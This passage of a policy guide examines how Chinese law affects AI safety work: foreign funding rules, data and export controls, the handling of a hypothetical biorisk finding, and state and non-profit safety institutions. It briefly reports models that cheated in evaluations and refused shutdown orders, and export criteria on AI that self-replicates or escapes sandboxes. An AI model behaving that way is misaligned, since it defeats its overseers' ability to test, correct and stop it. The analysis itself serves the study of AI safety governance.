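The ban also covers commercial contracts, at least when the customer is a non-profit. Article 9 forbids an unregistered foreign group to finance or "entrust" work in the mainland, and a research contract is a way of entrusting work. According to 2017 guidance from Beijing Normal University, the police would look especially closely at contracts that seemed designed to evade the law. A foreign AI company that buys model testing from a Chinese firm for its own business is in a different position, since neither side is a non-profit.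 But a safety charity that bought the same tests to support its research programme would probably be funding an activity in China.

### What happened to groups that relied on foreign grants

Holbig and Lang describe how many foreign non-profits worked closely with local partners before 2017. Many grassroots groups were unregistered or held only a business licence, and ICNL says numerous foreign donors have confirmed that they can no longer legally fund or work with such groups.

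Shawn Shieh, a researcher on Chinese civil society, found that many Chinese non-profits once received 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from abroad, but came to receive 80 to 90 per cent from Chinese sources in the years after the law. His finding is reported in *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It covers many groups, not the whole sector, and does not show whether their total income rose or fell. It also cannot include groups that closed when their foreign money stopped.

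The government had reason to want this change, because officials could supervise both the donors and the spending when groups raised their money at home. A group that ran a school for migrant children could replace much of its foreign funding with Chinese money. Groups working on subjects that Chinese donors avoid were less likely to be able to do so.

### Why lawful money still invites suspicion

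Filing a grant makes it legal, but the authorities still distrust foreign funding. According to ICNL, they closely watch Chinese groups that take foreign money and sometimes harass them. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency, has an office that monitors non-profits. Chinese groups have generally had to report contacts with foreigners, and some have needed approval before accepting a donation or a visit. ICNL traces part of this distrust to China's history with foreign powers and says Xi Jinping's government has revived it.

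The text of the law is more welcoming than this climate suggests. Article 4 protects lawful activities, and Article 8 promises rewards to foreign groups that make outstanding contributions to public welfare. But ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* points out that Party and government discussions of the law put security first. Officials who approve a university's foreign grants have the same reasons for caution as those who sponsor foreign groups' offices.

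AI safety adds a difficulty because officials may distrust the subject itself. ChinaTalk describes a common view that the Party regards warnings about AI catastrophe as Western paranoia or a strategy to hold China back. It calls this view incomplete, since Xi himself has spoken about controlling AI risks. But an official who did regard the warnings that way would more readily suspect a project with an American funder. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would permit large-scale foreign funding for Chinese organisations even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risks.

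### Pressure on the donor's side

Donors also face criticism at home. In December 2025 the Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group in New York, published research by the consultancy Strategy Risks on Western links with two state-backed laboratories. *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reports that the two, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, have written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. Some of the work concerned tracking people in crowds or recognising them by how they walk. A senior scientist from a company that built a policing system used in Xinjiang has directed the Shanghai institute since 2020. The institute is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes safety research.

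The funding evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The researchers counted 17 acknowledgements of American agencies in the Shanghai institute's papers, 13 of them to the National Science Foundation. A paper usually acknowledges a grant to any of its authors, so these acknowledgements don't show that American money went to Shanghai. The report says Chinese laboratories are rarely direct recipients. In the British case, a $13 million programme at the University of Bath listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner. The stronger complaint, that joint research gives the laboratories knowledge, would also apply to a privately funded project.

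A safety foundation could answer that tests for loss of control have little to do with surveillance, but it would still need to examine the whole institution, because one laboratory may do both kinds of work. The Human Rights Foundation also criticised AI ethics centres, saying that only two of about 30 had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI. A foundation that condemned them publicly would satisfy this critic but would probably lose its next Chinese partner.

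Under American tax law, a private foundation that funds a foreign organisation must generally either establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity or monitor how it spends the money. Public universities usually meet the equivalence test more easily than new associations do.

### Chinese money for AI safety in 2026

China's own public research budget is large and growing. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main funder of basic research, has a 2026 budget of 41.86 billion yuan for its Natural Science Fund (CGTN, 2026). In August the foundation announced more than 69,560 new projects, about 31 per cent more than the year before, according to Jin's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*. The number of projects in a programme for young researchers rose by half.

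Some of this money could fund safety research under another name. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* invites work on explainable AI, which overlaps with interpreting what happens inside a model. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Department of Management Sciences Emergency Management Project Phase II* describes a call that the foundation opened in June 2026 on AI's effects on the economy and society. That call could suit a university researcher in AI policy. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* describes a separate national programme, which funds next-generation AI but limits how many state projects one scientist may lead or join. A new non-profit would usually have to work through an established host institution.

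ChinaTalk writes that "Independent Chinese AI safety has basically no money," and estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year. In China, a handful of state-backed institutions do most AI-safety work alongside other duties. The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier-safety research and also builds its own models. CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, started with no separate budget or staff and relies on its members' existing employees.

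Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and ChinaTalk notes that one or two of them could finance a sizeable field. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total. Health received 37 per cent of donations, education 25 per cent and scientific research around 10 per cent. ChinaTalk attributes donors' caution partly to the Charity Law, which encourages giving to causes the state already recognises, and partly to scandals that damaged trust in charities.

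A Chinese donor who wanted to support AI safety could give to a registered organisation or create a charitable trust, in which a trustee manages money for a public purpose. At the end of 2023 there were 1,655 such trusts, worth more than 6.52 billion yuan in total. Donors to a non-profit can deduct their gifts from tax only if the non-profit has an official rating of at least 3A, among other conditions, and a new group has to wait for its first rating.

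Companies have begun to spend more on AI safety. ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up an Alignment and Preparedness team in the autumn of 2026 and advertised for ten researchers, according to The News' *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of its model developers and said it would seek independent checks through universities and other institutions. If it pays for those checks, they could provide useful income for Chinese evaluators, though ByteDance would be paying for checks on its own work.

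Firms also sell developers help with the government's filing process for public AI services, which more than 6,000 companies have completed, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Most of the demand for this help comes from rules on content and registration. A testing company could support itself on this work, but its clients would not be paying for research into loss of control.

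The funding shortage has lasted for years. In 2023, the forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* said that the founder of the only group then doing technical alignment work in China was paying for everything personally and could not navigate Western non-profit funding. Safety research has since grown, but funding is still short for work that no university, company or ministry has asked for.

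### One grant, five applicants

Suppose a private US foundation with no office in China has 200,000 dollars, about 1.4 million yuan, to fund a year of research in Beijing on how to test whether AI systems evade human control. Five applicants want the money.

| Applicant | Can it take the grant? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Yes | The university approves the project and files a temporary activity |
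| Registered association | Yes | Its superiors approve, its charter covers the work, and it files |
| Company | No | A company cannot be the Chinese partner |
| Unregistered group | No | It cannot file, and it may itself be illegal |
| Individual | No | An individual cannot be the Chinese partner |

The university laboratory is the best candidate. The university would sign the agreement, receive the money in its own account and report on the spending within 30 days of the project's end. The work would also have to match the project's filed description. If the laboratory later used the grant to campaign for a law on AI, the project would no longer match that description and might count as political.

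The association could take the money on similar terms, but its supervising unit would have to approve the project, and its Party organisation might have to give an opinion on a large foreign donation. If it is a charity, it would also disclose the cooperation in its annual report. The foundation might also have more work, since American tax rules could require it to monitor a small association's spending closely.

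Neither a business licence nor renaming the grant a "service contract" would make the company an eligible partner, even if it is legitimate and the best at testing models. The unregistered group is in the worst position, because accepting the money would expose its members to detention under Article 46 if they knew that the foundation had not filed, and would draw attention to a group that officials could already ban. The group would have to register as a non-profit before it could apply.

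The individual may be a talented researcher whom the foundation would fund anywhere else. If the university employs them, they could lead the laboratory's project, with the university as the real partner and in control of the money. A professor who put their name on somebody else's project would be helping to disguise the funding.

Opening an office might make it possible to fund an individual or a company. Article 9's funding ban applies to foreign groups that have neither registered nor filed, and the law does not expressly limit a registered office's grants to the four kinds of eligible partner. The supervising unit would have to approve the spending in the office's annual plan, and the money could not finance profit-making. The office still could not fund the unregistered group, because under the 2021 notice organisations must have no dealings with illegal ones. An office would not be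 worth the time and money for a single grant of 200,000 dollars.

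## Moving data, results and technology across the border

Even when a grant for a laboratory's research is lawful, other laws govern whether the results may leave China. They apply to purely technical work by both Chinese and foreign groups. The oldest cover secrecy and espionage. Two laws from 2021 cover data, and the government has added controls on data and technology since June 2026.

### State secrets and espionage

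The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, protects classified information about national security and interests, including information on science and technology. State bodies and institutions with classification powers decide what is secret, and the national secrecy administration and its provincial offices settle doubtful cases. Nobody may send classified material abroad without approval. The 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but would do some harm if it leaked. It tells officials to guard against leaks that arise when someone combines pieces of data that look harmless separately.

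An independent safety group is unlikely to hold classified files unless it works with a ministry, a defence supplier or a state laboratory, but it may not know whether its material is classified. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced the American geologist Xue Feng to eight years in prison over the sale of a database of Chinese oil wells. His supporters said officials had classified the database only after the sale. The Criminal Law also punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies "intelligence" to foreign organisations. The Supreme People's Court defined this in 2001 as unpublished matters that concern national security and interests, so an unpublished test result could qualify even if it is not classified.

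Since July 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law, which the Ministry of State Security enforces, has defined spying more broadly. The definition now covers obtaining or supplying "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests for a foreign organisation, even if no intelligence agency is involved. The law does not define what is related to national security. Officers may inspect electronic devices and detain a person for up to 15 days for conduct that falls short of a crime.

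Officials say the law does not target normal business, research cooperation or academic exchange. But two months before it took effect, the authorities raided Capvision, a firm that arranged paid interviews between foreign clients and Chinese specialists. State television accused it of helping foreigners obtain sensitive information. A foreign safety group that paid engineers at Chinese AI companies to describe unpublished models would look much like one of Capvision's clients.

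### Data and personal information

The Data Security Law of 2021 applies to almost any handling of data in China and sorts data by the harm a leak could do. The most sensitive category is core data, followed by important data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, broadly defines important data as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Nobody may send important data abroad until the Cyberspace Administration has assessed the transfer, and the assessment can take 45 working days or longer. The law also forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval.

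Rules from March 2024 make it easier for researchers to send data abroad. A group need not submit data for assessment as "important data" unless a regulator has notified it, or announced publicly, that the data fall into that category. Data from academic cooperation can go abroad without review if they contain neither important data nor personal information gathered in China. Most benchmark scores and test code should qualify.

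The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, covers information about identifiable people. Anyone who relies on consent to send it abroad must tell the people concerned and get their separate consent for the transfer. A group that sends ordinary information on fewer than 100,000 people a year needs no further procedure. Sending sensitive information, such as health records, requires a standard contract or a certification, or an official assessment if it covers 10,000 people or more. Serious breaches can cost an organisation up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its annual turnover. The law would apply to a safety group that studied real users' conversations with a chatbot, or tested whether a model helped volunteers with a task. The group can avoid these requirements by making the records truly anonymous before sharing them.

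The regulator treats data stored in China as exported if somebody abroad can view or download it, so giving a colleague in London a login to a server in Beijing counts as an export.

### The yearly data assessment

The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the police ministry issued measures on data-security risk assessment on 18 June 2026, effective 20 August. Anyone who processes important data must now carry out a full assessment at least once a year (National Law Review, 2026). They should also consider another after a major change, and official commentary gives AI model training and new cross-border transfers as examples. The measures encourage but do not require other data processors to carry out an assessment at least once every three years.

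A group may do the assessment itself or hire a firm, but it may not use the same firm for more than three years in a row. It must keep each report for at least three years and submit the annual report to its regulator within 20 working days of finishing. The Cyberspace Administration, the telecoms regulator, the police and the state security authorities share the reports, so the ministry that investigates espionage may see an account of data transfers to a foreign partner.

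Provincial or national authorities can order an assessment by a certified firm after a large leak, or if they see a significant risk to national security or the public interest. The organisation must then give the firm access to its systems, logs and premises. An organisation that fails to meet these duties can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the people responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fines can be higher if the organisation refuses to correct the problem or a large leak follows. The annual assessment does not replace the separate review of transfers abroad.

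A small laboratory that tests language models on public questions probably holds no important data. That could change if it borrowed records from a hospital or a power company to make its tests realistic, so it should first ask the supplier how officials classify the records.

### Technical staff and training abroad

The State Council's regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, mainly cover money, but they also cover knowledge that people carry abroad. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, says in a 2026 guide that the regulations forbid investors to transfer controlled technology and related data by posting staff or giving technical training. Violators can lose the right to invest abroad for up to three years. Jennings (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that the law firm Charltons reads the rule similarly.

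The regulations define investment broadly. China Briefing's *China's New ODI Regulation* (2026) lists financing, guarantees and indirect control as well as ordinary purchases. The regulations cover companies, other organisations and, for the first time in rules at this level, individuals resident in China, although the government has not yet issued detailed rules for individuals. A Chinese laboratory that financed a sister company abroad and then sent engineers to train its staff could fall under the ban. The regulations probably do not apply to a professor who gives a guest lecture at a foreign university, because the lecture involves no investment, but secrecy and export rules still do.

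Officials told Xinhua that geopolitical risks had grown and that ministry-level rules no longer adequately protected investors and the national interest. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) argues that the state has gained "tremendous power" over investment abroad by every kind of organisation and individual.

### The proposed export controls on AI

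On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that would be prohibited and 17 that would need a licence.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the proposal was still a draft in early December. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described the final scope as undecided, and on 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal.

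One part is already in force. Since 16 October, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) has required anyone exporting a listed technology to register with the ministry first, even if the export was already under way. This covers transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take control of it, as in the blocked sale of the startup Manus to Meta. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. Exporters must name the recipient and the country, describe the use and estimate the value. They must also decide for themselves whether the list covers their technology, according to the ministry's answers to journalists, which the technology news site IT之家 printed in full.

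Some of the listed technologies are close to what safety researchers build for their tests. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the prohibited group includes AI that writes and disguises malicious code, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure or defence systems. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, adds that the criteria include self-replication and escaping sandboxes, the isolated environments in which researchers run risky programs. A laboratory that builds an agent to measure these abilities might be unable to send it abroad. Exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would need a licence, as would exporting highly accurate detectors of AI-generated content.

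A licence would also be necessary for the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Source code, architecture designs, and methods for training models or running them efficiently are also on the list. A model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
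- it ranks in the global top ten on measures such as overall performance or usage

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed the first test by 20 October, but four had passed the second. The draft does not say whose rankings count, and the measures include safety performance, so a small model could become subject to export control because it ranked well on safety.

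Models trained on important data would need a licence whatever their size, unless the data were legally public or made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and met other conditions. Models trained on core data could not leave China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these rules could restrict the weights even if the original data never left the country.

### Exemptions and the government's reasons

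The export controls would not cover AI technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. They also would not cover access to a restricted model through an app or an API, the interface through which one program uses another. Giving a foreign group the model's weights so that it could run the model itself would count as an export.

The ministry also promises automatic licences for releasing technology as open source, for joint research that uses overseas resources, and for work on international standards. It told Xinhua that these exports could go ahead almost as soon as the exporter reported them. Safety testing is not on the list, so a laboratory would have to present it as joint research or standards work to qualify. The wording implies that a first open-source release needs a licence, even though the technology becomes exempt once it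 is public. ChinaTalk notes that the current registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing.

China does not yet have a procedure for issuing automatic licences for technology exports. Colville points out that an automatic licence for imported goods usually takes ten working days. Ordinary technology licences are slower, since the ministry has 30 working days to review an application. The exporter may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party until the ministry has approved the application in principle. Joint projects often develop from informal conversations, so researchers might have trouble saying when negotiations began.

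The government's stated reasons for the proposed export controls overlap with the concerns of AI-safety groups. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's concern that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could obtain AI that attacks critical systems, and its aim of keeping AI under human control. The ministry calls the revision routine, but Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance" and that Beijing was signalling its willingness to act in industries where China has a growing edge.

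Colville expects the ministries to monitor open-source releases more than obstruct them, because openness is central to China's AI strategy. That seems more likely, though the same powers would let the ministries delay or block a particular release later. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models efficiently, and Colville was not certain whether a release like that would need a licence under the draft.

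### Testing models, sharing questions and hosting visitors

Open-weight Chinese models are the easiest to test. A foreign group can download one and run it on its own computers without a Chinese partner, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with several DeepSeek models in 2025. Chinese researchers can also share their test scores, as long as these do not reveal secrets or personal data. But developers of open-weight models rarely release everything, and an engineer who sends a foreign colleague a model's unpublished training code may be exporting controlled technology.

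Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. An individual engineer's consent is not enough, because since 2021 the Criminal Law has specifically punished obtaining or supplying trade secrets for foreign organisations. If the developer agrees, foreign researchers can test what the model can do by sending it questions through an API, without receiving controlled technology. Much interpretability research, however, requires access to the weights or to the activity inside the model. Handing over the weights of a model that met one of the draft's tests would require registration, but it is unclear whether recordings of a model's internal activity would count as part of its core technology.

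Reporting a dangerous capability abroad is more sensitive than sharing an average score. Software vulnerability rules in force since 2021 forbid giving information about undisclosed flaws in network products to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. If a Chinese model found a serious flaw in a common web browser, the testers could tell the browser's maker, but they could not send the details to a foreign AI institute until the flaw was public. They could probably report that the model can find such flaws. The recipient also matters, because the American center belongs to the department that enforces export controls against China.

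Test questions about weapons raise problems in both countries. China's Export Control Law covers technical data related to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, including certain biological and chemical materials. A question about a known fact may be harmless on its own, but a large set with expert answers could amount to a manual. Researchers can use questions that are already public, such as the 3,668 in the WMDP benchmark, which was published in 2024 after its most hazardous items were removed. If they need harder questions, each side can write its own, test models in its own country and exchange only the scores. The scores would be harder to compare, but neither side would have to send its questions abroad.

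These laws still apply when a Chinese organisation hosts a visiting researcher. The Export Control Law, for example, covers giving controlled items to a foreigner inside China. The host should decide in advance which projects and files the visitor may use, and keep classified work separate. It would also be sensible to give the visitor an account that works only in the laboratory, because using it from abroad after the visit would be a cross-border transfer. Chinese researchers who go abroad face a similar question about the files on their laptops.

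### A model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose a registered non-profit laboratory in Beijing, with no foreign funding, is testing a model for a Chinese company that plans to release the weights in six weeks. The laboratory finds that the model can guide people with little training through problems in growing a dangerous virus that would normally take a specialist to solve. It wants to warn colleagues at a British university and at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

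The laboratory should first restrict access to the test records and tell the company. The laboratory will almost certainly need the company's written consent to tell anyone else, because the contract probably makes the results confidential. The company could fix the problem or postpone the release. If it refused to do either, the contract would still bind the laboratory.

The laboratory would next need to consult its supervising unit and perhaps its Party organisation. A university laboratory would instead consult the university's secrecy and international offices. Probably none of these bodies has handled such a case.

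It is less clear which government body should hear about it. China's rules on generative AI make companies that offer services to the public responsible for correcting and reporting illegal content, but don't clearly assign any duty to an outside tester. The Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry and the health authorities could each claim an interest. Under the Biosecurity Law, only government agencies may publish major biosecurity risk warnings. A private message to two colleagues is not obviously publication, but officials might disagree if the message reached the press.

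The laboratory would do best to separate what its colleagues need to know from what they would only like to see. The table gives a likely reading of the law, but no published decision has tested that reading.

| What the laboratory might send | Approval needed | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A general warning that does not name the model | Its superiors, and the company if the contract covers it | Whether the warning is "intelligence" |
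| The model's name and scores | The company and its superiors | Whether officials would classify the finding |
| The test questions and answers | A check with MOFCOM on dual-use controls | How much detail turns a question into controlled data |
| The model's answers about the virus | Registration now if they contain listed technology, and probably no lawful route later | Whether AI-written instructions count as that technology |
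| The weights before release | The company, and registration now or a licence later if the model is on the list | How quickly a licence would arrive |

The model's answers are the most hazardous item apart from the weights. The October proposal would prohibit exporting certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or making them more dangerous by growing them through repeated generations. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exemptions for other biomedical technology do not apply to this entry. The announcement's exemption for published work covers AI technology, so the laboratory could not safely assume that it protects an answer about pathogens that the model assembled from published papers. Advice on merely growing a virus might fall outside the entry, so a specialist would have to read every answer to determine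 whether the entry covers it.

The laboratory should ask for permission to send a short warning, with the model's name and a score if the company agrees. The British researchers do not need the dangerous answers to act on the warning, because they could test the model with their own questions through the company's API, or on their own computers after the release. The laboratory should get any official approval in writing, and record what it sent and to whom.

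Time is the main difficulty, because none of the laws described above offers a quick route for sending urgent safety warnings to foreign researchers, and six weeks could easily pass while offices consult one another. Once the weights are public, the British group can study the model freely, but so can everyone else. The laboratory could do more good by persuading the company or a Chinese regulator to delay the release, which would not require sending anything abroad.

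Naming a biological risk is not forbidden in itself. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an English-language report on Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory said it could not rule out that most of them had reached its warning level for biological and chemical risks. But the laboratory is state-backed, and its report covered many models rather than issuing an urgent warning about one company's product. A small independent group should not assume that officials would treat it the same way.

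### Whether joint research is still practical

The argument that these rules make joint research impractical is mainly that they are vague. Researchers cannot always tell whether a result is important data, intelligence or a restricted technology, and they may be detained or fined if they guess wrong. A cautious university may refuse the project. Colville also argues that the October proposal damages open research by giving ministries control over work that researchers have traditionally shared and checked among themselves.

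Yet joint work has continued. In April 2025 researchers from Chinese and Western institutions, including Fudan University and the American group Redwood Research, jointly proposed minimum safeguards for AI systems that do AI research. Chinese scientists also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities published that May. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had a Chinese member on its advisory panel, and a second edition followed in February 2026. All of this came after the revised espionage law took effect, and about four years after the two data laws. Chinese laboratories have also kept publishing evaluations, and the Shanghai laboratory issued an updated risk report in early 2026.

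Most of this cooperation relied on ideas, public models and published results. Joint evaluations of unreleased systems are much harder to find. In July 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes published joint tests of AI agents, but China was not a member and took no part. Chinese law cannot be the only reason such evaluations are hard to find, since companies everywhere guard unreleased models and Western governments have security concerns about working with Chinese laboratories.

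The effects of the newer rules cannot be judged from the record before mid-2026. Even papers published this autumn mostly describe work that began before the outbound-investment regulations took effect, and the export catalogue is not final. A foreign group planning a project for 2027 could start with a shared test method, run it on models that are already public and let each side keep its own questions and raw data. It should leave any exchange of weights to a later agreement, after MOFCOM has published the final catalogue and researchers know how long an automatic licence takes to obtain.

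## Influencing AI policy and staying independent

China's leaders now publicly support work on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most capable AI systems. A group in Beijing can therefore discuss the risk of losing control of AI with a ministry without first defending the subject. It is less certain that officials would welcome a group they neither run nor fund.

### What the leadership has endorsed

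In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also asked for better measures "to forestall loss of control".

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She was not sure that Xi meant what safety researchers abroad mean, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and she connected the change to Chinese models catching up with American ones. Both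 comments appear in DigiChina's collection of expert views, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

On 14 September the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. State institutes, research bodies and companies drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee had listed AI escaping human control in version 1.0 two years earlier, but only as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In the new version it warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

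The framework is guidance, not law, and it covers much more than frontier risk. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, it discusses real cases of models that cheated in evaluations and refused orders to shut down, but it also lists "cognitive warfare", other countries' export controls and threats to ideological security. Officials may therefore expect a group that offers help with "AI safety" to test for forbidden political content too.

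In mid-November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations, and that such AI could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports his judgement and adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

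### Who may speak about it

Officials have been much less receptive when the warnings come from American companies. In September the heads of several of these companies called for slower development of the most advanced AI. China Daily, a state newspaper, called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering", as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported. The next day Guo said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He accepted the risk but objected to the people raising it and to their proposal. A Chinese group that repeated the proposal would probably meet the same objection.

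Independent non-profits are also hard to find among the organisations that write the rules. Xi's speech mentioned governments, businesses, researchers and the United Nations but no non-governmental organisations. The 22 organisations named as drafters of TC260's January 2026 draft guide to securing AI applications were state institutes and laboratories, two state-owned banks and six technology companies. The list ends with "and others", so it may omit smaller contributors.

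In March the committee set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its four vice-chairs come from a research institute of the police ministry, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a security evaluation centre and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. These details come from AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing group Concordia AI that is unrelated to the 2023 forum post of the same name.

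Small groups can still contribute to TC260's work. The committee published the January guide as a draft for comment, so a laboratory could send it a test method or point out a mistake. Its 2026 priorities include guardrails for AI models and the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A technical group would have more to offer on these subjects than on the committee's data protection work. Loss of control is not a separate priority, so a researcher who cares mainly about that would probably have to raise it under agent safety.

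### How insiders built CnAISDA

Scientists and former officials turned a minority concern into an institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic AI risks since at least the late 2010s. Some signed international statements in 2023, and that November China attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. In June 2024 Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. The next month the Party leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not specify which risks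 it meant.

Several groups then competed for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute before one existed. The scientist Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and showed a similar name on a slide at the United Nations in September. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit.

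CnAISDA's best-known supporters were already influential. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. All three work at Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number the association used. Fu does not appear on the association's website but publicly announced its launch.

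CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Singer and colleagues argue that this structure let the government avoid choosing a winner among rival institutions and keep its options open. Canada, France and India also share the work among existing bodies, so the structure alone is not a sign of weak commitment. The association's name may be such a sign, because "safety" comes before "development" in the English version but after it in the Chinese.

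When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, the association mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government. It did not test models itself, though several of its members did. It had no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's website was only in English.

CnAISDA's tie to the government was also unclear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support" but did not name the agency. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. They also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions. Even so, the document CnAISDA presented in Paris called for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It listed "civil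 organizations" and individuals among those who should cooperate on safety.

Despite that language, a new non-profit could not easily copy CnAISDA. CnAISDA's founders had ministerial experience, international reputations or senior university posts before they started it, and Singer and colleagues describe no procedure for outside groups to join. A small group could more realistically pursue a joint project with one of CnAISDA's members.

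### Concordia AI's place outside the state

Concordia AI, which calls itself an independent social enterprise, comes closest to the kind of organisation the reader might want to set up. It works from Beijing and has an office in Singapore. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about AI risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

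Much of its influence comes from bringing people together. In July 2026 it held a safety forum at the World AI Conference, with speakers including Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Earlier that year it helped two Tsinghua centres, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups organise an unofficial workshop on AI crises alongside the Munich Security Conference. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the first International AI Safety Report.

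The group also does technical work. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "red lines" that developers should never let a model cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A Concordia researcher also co-wrote an index of the safety features of AI agents that companies had released.

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform regularly publishes results from its own tests. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. After a new version of the platform came out in July, AI Safety in China reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Developers would not have welcomed either result, but both headlines described the whole field rather than a single company.

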